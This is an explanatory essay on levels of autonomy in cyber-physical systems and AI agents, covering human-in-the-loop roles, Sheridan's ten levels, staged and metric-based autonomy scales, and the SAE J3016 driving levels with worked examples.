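# Levels of autonomy in cyber-physical systems and how much control people should keep

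## Cyber-physical systems and the human's place in the control loop

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on the physical world in a closed loop. Examples include cars that keep their own distance from the traffic ahead, drones, driverless trains and the controllers that balance a power grid. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, written by a public group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up in 2014, treats timing as central to the definition, since the software has to finish calculating while the result is still useful.

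In a closed loop, the machine's action changes what its sensors measure, so each correction shows up in the next measurement. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it gives out heat for an hour whether the room is cold or not. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature and switching the heater on or off in response. The first feedback mechanism in the historical record, according to Antsaklis (2011) in *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, is a water clock that Ktesibios built in the third century BC. Software has since allowed closed loops to handle a wider range of situations, so people can hand over more kinds of tasks.

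NIST lists several roles a person can have in a cyber-physical system, which are controlling it or sharing control of it, using it, consuming its output, and being measured and acted upon by it. A pedestrian in front of a self-braking car has the last role. Arguments about human control are mostly about the controller, but the pedestrian bears part of the risk and has no control over the car.

### Once round the loop

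A car on a motorway can be set to follow the car ahead at a set distance. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings. Software turns these into a description of the scene that includes the road, the barrier and a vehicle 60 metres ahead and getting closer. Castro, Mosterman and colleagues (2019) add in *Challenges in the Operation and Design of Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* that the car has to combine several sensors because each kind has blind spots. Planning software then breaks the goal into manoeuvres, and a lower layer of control converts each manoeuvre into commands to the throttle, brakes and steering. The car slows, and the next readings show a wider gap.

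A hypothetical drone inspecting a power line goes through the same steps. It films the line and records its own position. Software picks out the wire, the pylon and a dark patch on an insulator that might be a crack. The drone then holds its course or moves closer, and the picture changes. Beneath this loop, a second, much faster one keeps the drone level in gusts of wind.

A person can enter at any of these points:

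| Step | Driver of the following car | Operator of the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Chooses the destination, top speed and gap | Chooses the stretch of line and the closest permitted distance |
| Sense | Watches the road as well | Watches the video feed |
| Interpret | Notices that the car is tracking a lorry in the next lane | Judges whether the patch is a crack or a shadow |
| Decide | Confirms or refuses a lane change | Approves or refuses a closer pass |
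| Act | Steers, brakes or switches the system off | Flies by hand, or orders the drone to land |

The time a person has to act varies widely between these entries. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) divides driving into three nested loops. The innermost loop controls steering and speed, with corrections that take milliseconds to seconds. The middle loop covers manoeuvres such as lane changes and junctions, which take seconds to minutes, and the outer loop covers the choice of destination and route, over minutes to hours. A person can approve a route and probably a lane change. But a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres per second, so if its inner loop runs ten times a second, it moves three metres between corrections. Nobody can approve corrections at that rate, so the driver must either make them or watch the machine make them. A demand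 for "a human in the loop" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which loop.

A designer cannot automate one control loop without affecting the others. Merat and colleagues point out that the three loops depend on each other, and that a driver who no longer steers gets fewer cues through the hands and body about what the car is doing. Those cues also helped the driver with manoeuvres.

### In, on and out of the loop

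A person is in the loop when the machine cannot complete a step unless they perform or approve it. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when they have no part while the system runs, although they may have set its goal beforehand.

One machine can combine all three. The drone's operator may be in the loop for a closer pass, on the loop while the drone flies along the wire, and out of the loop for balancing against gusts. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, use the military's "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle of decision-making to make the same point, that a machine may have a good deal of autonomy at one stage and hardly any at another. Their example is the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which finds targets by itself with motion detectors but has no autonomy in movement,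 navigation or firing.

So far the three terms have described the role a design gives a person. Merat and colleagues use them to describe the state a driver is actually in. By their definitions, a driver is in the loop while physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, and on the loop while only monitoring it. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring means understanding the situation and how it is likely to develop, not just looking at it. They treat the three states as regions of a continuum. For instance, a steering system that pushes back against the driver's hands keeps the driver partly in the loop.

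SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the J3016 standard that defines the well-known levels of driving automation, classifies people by their role, even when they neglect it. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance is still the driver.

Both usages are useful, because a lawyer or a designer needs to settle who is supposed to be watching, while a safety researcher needs to know whether anyone is. But assigning someone to watch doesn't establish that they are watching. A person's assigned role can also differ from the control they exercise when they have to approve every action. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the system recommends exercises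 "little, if any, judgment". That operator has a role in the loop, but it is hard to see what the role adds.

### Automation, autonomy and capability

Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. The machine need not adjust to circumstances. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, give the example of a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time and burns some of it. A toaster that senses how brown the bread is and stops accordingly has a little autonomy, which is the ability to pursue a given goal under uncertainty without human intervention.

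Autonomy comes in degrees, which Antsaklis ties to how much people have to intervene to achieve a particular goal. A car and its driver, taken together, are fully autonomous for the goal of holding a lane at a steady speed, since they need no outside help. The car's control systems alone are only semi-autonomous for that goal.

Antsaklis also defines "autonomous" as having "the ability and authority for self-government", but in practice a system can have much of one and little of the other. Authority here means what people let the system do unprompted. A car may be perfectly able to change lanes but have little authority to do so, because the manufacturer or a regulator requires the driver to confirm every change. The opposite happens when a driver switches on lane-keeping on a country road with worn markings and then looks at a phone, leaving a system that can barely detect the lane to keep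 the car in it alone. This second mismatch is more dangerous, and it can arise without any malfunction because the driver creates it by looking away.

Goodrich and colleagues find the same split in the literature, where some definitions of autonomy concern what a robot can do and others concern its relationship with people, such as who may start, stop or interrupt it. They side with capability and propose a measure. Take every course of events that the robot's algorithm can produce within a time limit, from any starting state, and call this set the behaviour potential, BP. Within it, the courses that reach the goal form the success potential, SP. Then

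fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

where the bars stand for the size of each set. A ratio of one means that the robot always succeeds without help. A thermostat scores one if its air conditioner is strong enough to cool the room in time. It needs nobody, and yet all it can do is switch something on and off. Independence from people is therefore poor evidence of capability.

The ratio also depends on the setting in which the machine operates. Goodrich and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a 17-by-17 grid with walls. When only 40% of its moves went in the intended direction, the best policy kept it circling near its starting corner, because the likely penalty for hitting walls in the narrow passages outweighed the reward at the far end. Fulfilment was high when 90% of moves went as intended, the time limit was longer and distant rewards carried more weight.

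However, the measure is an incomplete guide to how much authority a machine should get, because it counts all failures alike. A drone that misses a cracked insulator and a drone that drops onto a road have both failed to reach the goal. A high ratio is a good reason to leave a machine alone where failure does little harm, but a much weaker one where failure can kill somebody.

### The edge of the system's competence

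Because performance depends heavily on the setting, engineers specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* quotes this definition from J3016. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight without snow. The car would then leave its domain at sunset, even if it stayed on the motorway.

Standardland's *fallback*, an entry in a database of standards terms, defines fallback as the response when a vehicle breaches the limits of its domain or a fault affects its ability to drive. Either a person takes over the driving or the system brings the vehicle to a safe state. If heavy spray blinds the sensors, for example, the car alerts the driver, who takes the wheel.

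SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, warns that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that a system able to perform one may be unable to perform the other. A car can therefore do all of the driving for hours and still need a person, who has had nothing to do in that time, to take over when it can no longer drive itself.

The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, in which a trip ends when it cannot safely continue. The standard example is a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) defines the aim as reducing the risk of a crash but does not specify by how much, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. Stopping in a live traffic lane, for example, may be safer than continuing to drive blind, but it is still dangerous. Stanford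 Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique of the term as ambiguous, and regulators are still revising the terminology. A May 2026 proposal on the draft UN regulation for automated driving, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with wording about a "mitigated" risk condition.

### Which steps should stay with a person

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under these rules, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, the system handles all the tactical and operational tasks, the inner two of the three driving loops. The 2016 edition of J3016 excludes the outer loop, which covers decisions about whether, when and where to travel, from the driving task, so a person normally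 still sets the goal.

It is debatable who should do each step between setting the goal and stopping the machine. The first question is which steps must stay with a person as the machine takes over more of them. The second is whether a person can still do those steps well once the machine has taken over the ones around them. The second question is easy to forget once the first is settled. A rule that assigns someone to watch the machine doesn't ensure that they will notice a problem.

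One common intuition is that people catch the machine's errors, because a person who understands the scene can step in when a car or drone meets something its designers never foresaw. Another is that people cause most of the errors, so each task they give up removes a source of accidents. Firlej and Taeihagh found both intuitions in US policy. A 2012 Department of Defense directive required weapon designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed a human driver.

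The intuitions that people make errors and that people catch them both need more support than they usually get. Castro and colleagues call human driving "error-prone" and cite more than 37,000 deaths on US roads in 2017. That figure doesn't show what caused the deaths, and it leaves out the collisions that drivers avoided. A fair comparison would also require knowing how a machine would have done on the same roads. Merat and colleagues point to experiments by Wickens and Kessel around 1980, in which pilots whom automation had left out of the manual control loop were slower to notice changes in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than those who had kept flying by hand. If drivers are like those pilots, they become worse at catching errors as they hand over more of the driving. Merat and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this claim was common for road vehicles but still lacked concrete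 evidence.

The two intuitions may be about different steps. A driver who keeps to a lane poorly during a long, dull hour could still understand sooner than the software why a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

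## General scales of autonomy and what they measure

If people do some steps better and machines do others better, a useful description of a machine has to record who does which. The best-known general scale for this came out of work on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate such vehicles from a distance, in particular their mechanical arms and sensors, and how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Their ten levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces a widely cited summary from 2000. In paraphrase, it goes like this:

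| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The person no longer has to think of them |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The person doesn't see the options it drops |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person judges a proposal instead of comparing several |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The computer acts, with consent |
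| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Silence counts as consent |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The person has no veto |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The person has to ask in order to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Asking no longer guarantees an answer |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The person has no part at all |

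The lower levels differ in how many options the person sees. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the computer needs from the person before it acts, and the levels from 7 upwards differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards. So the scale measures three things in turn, and its steps are not equally important. Suppose the software of a drone inspecting a power line detects a dark patch on an insulator and proposes a closer pass while the operator is on the phone. At level 5 the drone waits for approval. At level 6 it flies in when the time for a veto runs out. The same operator might notice no difference between levels 8 and 9. The scale also leaves out the length of the veto period, so ten minutes and half a second both count as level 6, although hardly anyone could veto an action in half a second.

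### A level for each stage

The ten levels appeared in 2000 under the title "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", according to *Automation in Aviation* by the US research organisation MITRE. All ten concern the choice of what to do, but a machine also has to gather and interpret information before the choice and carry it out afterwards. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

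They offered the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argue that the choice matters because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A designer who follows the model picks a level for each stage, then considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary criteria.

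As an example, suppose two drones inspect power lines. The scores are illustrative and run from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic) for every stage.

| Stage | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | 8: the camera follows the line by itself, and the operator can redirect it | 2: the operator picks and frames each shot |
| Analyse it | 4: software enlarges odd patches, and the operator judges whether they are cracks | 9: software sorts the patches into cracks and shadows |
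| Decide | 5: the drone proposes a closer pass and waits for approval | 6: the drone goes closer unless the operator vetoes it within ten seconds |
| Act | 9: the drone flies the pass | 9: the drone flies the pass |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Both drones have an average score of 6.5 and a top score of 9, and their scores for the decision stage alone differ by one point. An electricity company would still find them very different. If drone A's inspection misses a cracked insulator, either the camera skipped it or the operator mistook the crack for a shadow. With drone B, either the operator never filmed it or the software mistook the crack for a shadow. Operators of drone A therefore need training in recognising cracks, while operators of drone B need training in searching the line methodically. Averaging the levels is also dubious because they are ranks, and there is no reason to think that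 going from 5 to 6 adds as much automation as going from 8 to 9.

### Goals and uncertainty

Levels and stages describe how a person and a machine divide the work. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, looks instead at what a system can achieve. He defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals (G) and a set of uncertainties (U) if it can achieve every goal in G, despite every uncertainty in U, without outside intervention. Calling a machine autonomous without specifying G and U is like calling a solution optimal without giving the criterion. An airport train and a city car may both have the goal of carrying passengers, but the train runs on fixed rails that nobody is likely to cross, while the car has to cope with pedestrians, traffic lights, bad weather and drivers who change lanes without warning.

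He writes the level of autonomy as

L = MG × MU

where MG measures the goals (their number, importance and complexity) and MU measures the uncertainties under which the system achieves them (their number, size and frequency). Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, could serve as MU. A second version uses the help that a system needs. If MI measures the outside interventions, and MI × MU = 1, then

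L = MG / MI

A simple thermostat needs residents to change its setting when they leave the house or go to sleep. A smart one detects whether anyone is home, so it needs less intervention to reach the same goal and has a higher level of autonomy.

Antsaklis's measure improves on the ratio that Goodrich and colleagues proposed, under which a thermostat gets a perfect score because it succeeds every time. On Antsaklis's measure, a device with one easy goal and few uncertainties scores low, however reliably it works.

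It is hard to choose numbers for this measure. In an appendix, Antsaklis scores the six levels of driving automation (0 to 5). He sets MG at 10 for all of them, assuming the goal is always to drive as well as a person under normal road conditions, and raises MU in roughly equal steps from 0.1 to 10. Level 4 then scores 80 out of 100. In an alternative version, he lowers the interventions in roughly equal steps from 10 to 0.1. Level 4 then scores 10/2, or 5 out of 100, and Level 3 drops from 60 to 2.5. Both versions rank the levels the same way, but the distances between them depend entirely on numbers he chose rather than measured.

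Antsaklis's measure cannot always even rank two systems. Suppose one drone can handle strong wind but not rain, and another has the opposite strengths. Neither handles all the uncertainties the other does, so anyone ranking them has to decide how to weigh wind against rain. Antsaklis concedes that comparisons become more complex when the systems' goals also differ. His definition is more useful than his measure because anyone applying the definition has to state the machine's purpose and the conditions in which it works.

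### Planning machines and connected machines

Castro and colleagues classify intelligent cyber-physical systems by the kind of behaviour a machine is capable of and by whether it works alone or in an ensemble of connected machines.

| | Reflexive | Reactive | Reasoned | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Automatic | Adaptive | Autonomous | Aware |
| In an ensemble | Distributed | Connected | Collaborative | Coallied |

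A reflexive machine follows a fixed rule that turns each measurement directly into a response. A reactive machine interprets its measurements and adjusts, like a thermostat that learns from past settings which temperatures people prefer. Reasoned behaviour means planning how to reach a goal, using models of the machine and its surroundings. A reflective machine would set its own goals after weighing their advantages and drawbacks. In 2019 Castro and colleagues knew of no such machine in general use and no working ensemble of them.

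Road junctions illustrate the ensembles. Synchronised traffic lights that share data from road sensors are a distributed system. In a connected system, a central coordinator calculates a suitable speed for each approaching vehicle and sends it to that vehicle, allowing for the difference between a car and an articulated lorry. In a collaborative system, the vehicles agree on a plan among themselves, without a coordinator.

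The ensemble axis matters for human control because it changes where a person would have to intervene. The driver of a car that gets its speed from a coordinator might still be able to brake, but braking gives the driver no control over the plan for the other vehicles. Someone monitoring the coordinator could change the plan but might know very little about any one car. None of the scales described so far accounts for this difference.

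The meaning of "autonomous" also differs between the two approaches. Castro and colleagues apply the word to machines that plan. Antsaklis deliberately leaves the method out of his definition, so a fixed controller can be autonomous for a modest goal. A drone that plans its own route would count as autonomous in the table above even if an operator had to approve every plan.

### Objections to levels

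In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon its debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the Board's reasoning. Several organisations had briefed the Board's task force on how such definitions could guide new designs. The task force, made up of retired senior officers, technologists and academics, unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

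The task force objected mainly to how people had used Sheridan's levels. Developers had taken them to mean that a person hands a complete task to the computer, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that the levels are increasingly difficult goals for a development programme to reach in turn. But a mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at once, and the division of work between person and computer can differ between functions and change over time. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues partly meet this objection because they allow several scores at once. However, a profile of those scores describes only one moment. Drone A's operator, for example, might approve closer passes on a calm day and fly them by hand in a gale.

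The Board's report told the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The report also recommended a framework with three facets to guide the design of autonomous systems. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) lists one of them as "cognitive echelon", meaning the scope of control. Someone who flies a single drone presumably needs different things from the software than a commander who runs a whole mission.

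Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy conflate two quantities, self-sufficiency and self-directedness, which correspond roughly to ability and authority. NASA did not fully use its early Mars rovers' capabilities for autonomous action because failure would have been so expensive. A large team of engineers managed the rovers closely instead. A single low score would not show whether a rover lacked ability or permission, and more engineering won't help a machine that lacks only permission. A machine with plenty of ability and authority can still cause trouble if the people working with it cannot tell what it is doing or predict what it will do next.

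They also doubt that the levels form a consistent order. Levels 8 and 9 support this doubt. A level 8 machine tells the operator nothing unless asked, but a level 9 machine may report whenever its software rates an event as important, so an operator who never asks questions can be better informed at the higher level.

They also object that levels present autonomy as a property of the machine alone. The Board had warned against treating autonomy as a "widget", or discrete component, when it is a capability of the larger system that people and machines form together. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a home thermostat, which works well unsupervised in a house but is not built to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The device is the same in both places, so its autonomy must depend partly on where it is and what it has to do. Antsaklis's definition allows for this by including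 the goals and the uncertainties, which are both missing from the ten levels.

Shneiderman attacks a different assumption, which is that more automation has to mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes:

- Airbags and anti-lock brakes combine high automation with low human control, since nobody has time to intervene.
- Cycling and playing the piano combine high human control with low automation, because people want the satisfaction of mastering them.
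- A mousetrap has little of either.
- Surgical robots show how automation can add to control, by letting surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both human control and automation. He also warns against too much of either. Boeing's designers believed that MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the 737 MAX, could not fail. The manual did not describe it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why some cars have a device that tests the driver's breath and keeps a drunk driver from starting the engine.

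He seems right about whole machines but less so about single decisions. A drone that keeps itself level in gusts frees its operator to concentrate on the insulators, so automating one function increases the operator's control over another. But for any particular closer pass, the drone either waits for approval or doesn't, and if it can proceed without approval, the operator has no power to approve the pass. The ten levels therefore describe a real trade-off when people apply them to one decision at a time, but they become misleading when someone uses them to sum up a vehicle.

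### What the scales are still good for

Sheridan claimed less for the levels than many of their users did. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken them "more seriously than were expected". Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan said in 2018 that he had never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation", and that he gave the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that did not suit their context.

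The scales are more clearly useful as descriptions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is a study of how people and computers performed together on a dynamic control task at various levels of automation. Part of its motivation was the idea that intermediate levels might keep operators involved and so improve their awareness of the situation. Testing that idea requires defining the levels between manual and automatic. Levels also give manufacturers, regulators and the public a common vocabulary, and even Antsaklis, who proposes a rival measure, calls the car industry's classification useful and descriptive.

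Researchers disagree more about whether these scales help designers. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special journal issue on the subject that opens with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on the assumptions behind such frameworks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the stages and levels he helped devise. He argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. A profile can show a designer the options, but the designer also needs evidence about how people behave under each one.

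### Choosing a level and inferring one

Some recent proposals treat the level of autonomy as a developer's choice. In Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, it is one of several design choices, and designers set it separately for each function, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Other proposals replace the scale with diagrams. Van Tuijn et al. describe Team Design Patterns, which show how the people and machines in a team share roles and responsibilities.

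Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the fullest case for the level as a design decision. Their subject is software agents that browse the web, run code or write documents for a user, and they define five levels by the role that the user has:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
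3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to take a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

To show that an agent's level of autonomy is separate from its capability, the paper describes an agent with the same model, tools and environment handling one request at all five levels. The request is for research on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user decides what to investigate, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. A manufacturer could likewise sell one inspection drone in several versions, with identical sensors and software but different rules about when it must consult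 the operator.

The comparison with physical machines has limits. An off-switch is a reasonable last resort for an agent that writes reports, but a drone that loses all power falls on whatever is below it. At the highest level, a physical machine also needs a way to reach a safe state.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The developer would have to apply again if either changed. If regulators adopted the idea for drones, an operator who moved one from open country to a city would need a new certificate.

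Such a body would need a way to check a developer's claim. Earlier work had proposed inspecting an agent's code, which takes little effort but does not capture how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks with a user standing by. In the first round the agent gets no help, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. Otherwise, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed to pass determines its level. Since an agent at level 1 would take five rounds, testers can save effort by starting at the level they expect.

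This test fits poorly with the argument that the level is independent of capability, because the least help a machine needs to succeed depends heavily on how capable it is. A drone that never consults its operator and often misses cracks would fail the first round and could not qualify for level 5, although in service it would fly without anybody's approval. To catch such a case, testers would have to record both what the drone does without asking and how much help it needs to succeed.

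## The six levels of driving automation

Road vehicles have their own scale, defined in J3016. SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014, taking most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) and adding one for full automation. The April 2021 edition is a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The two organizations began revising it in August 2023, but the 2021 edition is still the published one.

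J3016 assigns levels to features instead of cars, which avoids the assumption, made by some users of Sheridan's levels, that a vehicle operates at a single level. One car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use, or Level 0 if they are all off.

### The driving task and the questions that fix a level

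The levels divide up what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything that someone or something must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing to respond to them
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures

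The list leaves out the outer driving loop, which is the choice of trip. The standard groups the third and fourth parts as "object and event detection and response". A short name for this is "watching the road", as long as that includes reacting to what one sees.

A feature counts as driving automation only if it does some of the driving on a sustained basis, both during events on the road and between them. Automatic emergency braking intervenes for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. A car with only old-fashioned cruise control, which holds a speed but doesn't respond to the car ahead, is also at Level 0.

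Five questions then fix the level:

1. Does the system steer or control speed? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road? If not, Level 2.
4. Does it also provide the fallback? If not, Level 3.
5. Is its operational design domain limited? If so, Level 4. If not, Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain | The person's duty while the system is on |
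|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Drive |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Do the rest of the driving and supervise the system |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Watch the road and step in without waiting for an alert |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Person | Limited | Be ready to respond to a takeover request or an obvious fault |
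| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited | None |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited | None |

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must also judge whether the conditions suit the system. Features at Levels 3 and 4 have to prevent their own use outside their domain. Features at the lower levels don't, so a driver may be able to switch on a motorway feature on a country lane. Even at Levels 4 and 5, someone has to check beforehand that the vehicle is fit to drive and decide whether to switch the system on.

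"Unlimited" at Level 5 means that the car can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still pull over and wait when it encounters a flood or a white-out snowstorm, and it may be limited to one country for legal or commercial reasons. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

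### From Level 2 to Level 3: who watches the road

A Level 2 system recognises some of the objects and events on the road, and the driver has to notice the rest. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an interview with Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, discusses General Motors' Super Cruise. Drivers can use it with their hands off the wheel, but it is Level 2 because it doesn't guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. If another car cuts in or a load falls off a lorry, the driver may have to react without warning. A camera therefore monitors the driver's face, and the system switches off if the driver isn't paying enough attention.

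At Level 3 the person may stop watching. SAE International calls this person the fallback-ready user and requires "receptivity" instead of monitoring, much as people can notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. The user should notice if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, and should take over even without a takeover request, but is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror. The user must therefore be awake, qualified to drive and able to take the controls, but can read a report while the system drives.

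A Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. By contrast, a Level 1 lane-centring feature can switch off when its camera fails, and the driver must then steer at once. Researchers disagree about whether someone who has been reading can take over safely in the time a Level 3 system allows.

Wendling insists that there is nothing between the two levels. A manufacturer can't claim that its car does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up" and then ask the driver to pay attention. A system that needs the driver's attention is at Level 2, however rarely it fails. Two cars could therefore drive identically in the same traffic even though only one of their drivers has to watch the road.

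### From Level 3 to Level 4: who provides the fallback

Level 3 and Level 4 systems both do all the driving within their domains, but they differ in what happens when they cannot continue. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself when there is a clear hard shoulder, but not when it breaks down on a bridge without one. Because it cannot guarantee a safe stop every time, it needs a person ready to take over. SAE International does not allow a manufacturer to call such a system "partial Level 4", even if it could stop safely in most foreseeable conditions.

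A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition whether or not anyone responds. Suppose a passenger falls asleep while the car drives itself along a motorway. Near the end of the motorway, the car alerts the passenger to resume driving. The standard does not count this alert as a takeover request, because the car will stop safely if the passenger stays asleep, although it will not finish the trip.

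The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is less clear when a car stops in its lane. If a Level 3 user ignores a takeover request for too long, some cars will stop where they are and turn on the hazard lights. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and leaves it outside the levels because it happens after the automated driving system has disengaged. A Level 4 system may also stop in its lane, but that stop counts as its fallback. The danger from the traffic behind could be the same in both cases. The levels differ in which part of the car is responsible for the stop and whether that part can always perform it.

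The person also has less authority at Level 4. A Level 3 system must hand over the driving as soon as the user asks, but a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has finished a tight bend or left a closely spaced convoy. Some Level 4 vehicles have no driver controls.

### Four systems put through the questions

The domains in this table are illustrative.

| System | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain | Level |
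|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | System controls speed, driver steers | Driver | Driver | Motorways in fair weather | 1 |
| Hands-free city system | System | Driver | Driver | Streets in one city | 2 |
| Eyes-off motorway system | System | System | Person in the driver's seat | Motorway traffic jams | 3 |
| Robotaxi with remote assistance | System | System | System | One city centre | 4 |

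Adaptive cruise control doesn't steer, so it is at Level 1. If the driver also turns on lane centring, the two together make Level 2.

Product names are an unreliable guide to a feature's level, so anyone classifying a feature has to find out what it does. SAE International excludes "lane keeping assistance" from the levels because it takes the term to mean a momentary correction. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the levels, puts lane keeping assistance at Level 1 and describes it as helping to keep the car centred.

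The hands-free city system is harder to accept as Level 2 because it does far more than a system that follows a motorway lane. Suppose it stops at red lights, gives way to pedestrians and turns at junctions while the driver's hands rest in their lap. The manufacturer still tells the driver to keep watching because the system won't recognise everything, so the answer to the third question is no. None of the questions concerns the driver's hands or how many manoeuvres the car can perform.

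A Level 3, or eyes-off, system can drive through a motorway traffic jam while the person in the driver's seat answers emails, but it prompts that person to take over when it reaches something it can't handle, such as a crash scene. Honda was the first manufacturer to sell a Level 3 car, in 2021, Kommersant reports, and Mercedes-Benz followed in 2023. If the same system could always reach a safe stop when nobody responded, it would be Level 4, even with a person still in the driver's seat.

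The robotaxi also does all the driving within its domain, and if a fault occurs, it parks at the side of the road and calls for help. Waymo's taxis are a real example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) classes them that way. Robotaxis may still get help from people in a control room, so it is reasonable to ask whether they belong on a lower level.

### Why remote assistance does not lower the level

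Suppose the robotaxi stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still steers, brakes and monitors the road, and it would still provide the fallback if something failed, so all five answers stay the same. SAE International therefore treats remote assistance as help with continuing the trip and doesn't count it as driving.

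In the SAE International interview, Wendling describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can only pass by crossing into the oncoming lane. She classes the car as Level 3 if a person in the control room steers it past remotely with a joystick, and as Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

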